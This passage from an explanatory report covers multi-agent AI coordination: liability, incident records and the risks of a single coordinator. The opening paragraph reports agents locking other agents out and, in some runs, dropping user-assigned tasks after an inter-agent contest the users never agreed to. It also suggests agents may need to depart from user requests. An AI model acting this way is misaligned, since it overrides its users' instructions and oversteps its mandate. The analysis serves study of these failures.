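Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent. Mythos-class agents often locked other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up the task their users had assigned. A contest may be a sensible way to end a conflict, but the users had not agreed to it. An agent that compromises for the good of the system may have to depart from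 what its user asked for.

The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* argues that better models cannot remove certain limits. According to a well-known theorem, if messages can take arbitrarily long and one participant may crash, no procedure without random choices can guarantee both that the participants agree and that they eventually decide. A more intelligent participant still cannot tell from silence alone whether another has crashed or is just slow. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and engineers get around it in practice with time limits and random choices, which capable agents could use too.

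### Who is responsible when every agent followed its instructions?

Hammond and colleagues see two legal difficulties. Liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and it may be unclear what the developer or user of an agent should have expected it to do. If several agents contributed to the harm, a court must also divide responsibility among the people behind them. Joint and several liability could help by letting an injured party recover the full amount from any one of those responsible, but it applies only once a court has found someone liable.

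A practical approach is to ask who could have foreseen and prevented the combination. In an earlier example, 200 agents each kept to a limit of 60 requests a minute but together overloaded a service that could handle 10,000. If each agent belonged to a different company, no company could have predicted the overload from its own use. The service's operator set the limit and could have worked out that the total was too high. Likewise, a company that runs both a performance agent and a cost agent can compare their thresholds.

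*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides these duties in advance between developers and the companies that deploy agents. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and examine how errors could spread. Deploying companies should test how agents behave together, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Both are responsible for testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. This division still leaves the gaps between organisations that Reid and colleagues describe, such as when agents move traffic between two cloud providers.

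Investigators can assign responsibility only if they can reconstruct what happened. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) finds that existing methods for tracing or constraining agents cover one agent or one turn at a time, not the system as a whole. To explain a combined failure, an incident record would need to answer questions like these:

| Question | What the record would need |
|---|---|
| How much of the load came from agents? | a label on each request that identifies the agent and its owner |
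| Did an agent act on stale information? | the time and version of everything it read and changed |
| Why did several agents act at once? | each agent's model, instructions, schedule and the signals it received |
| Did one agent's repair undo another's? | all their actions in a common order |
| Would the failure have happened without a particular agent? | enough of the system's earlier state to replay events without it |

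Most public incident reports contain little of this information. GitHub's account of its August 2026 outage, for example, omits the share of traffic that came from agents. Companies may also be reluctant to share their agents' instructions. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to invest too little in incident-reporting tools and suggest that governments may need to support them.

Even with a complete record, investigators may not be able to identify a single agent as the cause. If a service fails only when agents A and B both act, removing either one prevents the failure. Investigators would have to replay the events with A alone, B alone and both together, much as Xia and colleagues tested code changes. They would have to repeat each replay many times, because a language model may act differently each time. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) call for monitoring and causal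 tracing of the whole system because no single agent has a complete view of it.

### The danger of one coordinator for everyone

A coordinator can prevent many of these conflicts, but its own mistakes affect every service it manages. Suppose ten services each have their own repair agent, and each agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, two or more services fail together on only about 0.4% of days, and all ten almost never do. If a single coordinator with the same error rate manages all ten, and each of its mistakes affects every service, they all fail together on 1% of days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when the coordinator makes a serious mistake, no healthy service is left to take over.

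Separate agents offer less protection if they run on the same model. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents this similar could also make the same mistake. So a company that replaces ten separate agents with a coordinator might lose less independence than the calculation suggests.

Mieczkowski and colleagues warn that a central coordinator can also become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. In their experiments, assigning tasks in advance reduced conflicts but left agents waiting longer for the slowest member of the team. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds per round with assigned tasks and 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own.

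When a coordinator serves people with different interests, it must also decide whose work comes first. Hammond and colleagues say that using one agent for several principals replaces the problem of cooperation with that of respecting all the principals' preferences, which is itself unsolved. In the merge queue, a release manager had already set the priorities. Rival companies that share a cloud provider have no such manager, and each would have reason to doubt a coordinator controlled by another.

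A coordinator does not always need full control. In its token-budget setting, *Worse Together* added a lead agent to teams of Claude agents while each user kept a separate agent. Some leads were the only agents that could change jobs, and others could only give advice. Both kinds improved the teams' results at every size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, both also did better than the single coordinator for groups of four and eight users, but not for groups of 16. An advisory lead can still give everyone bad advice, but the other agents can check that advice and keep working if the lead stops.
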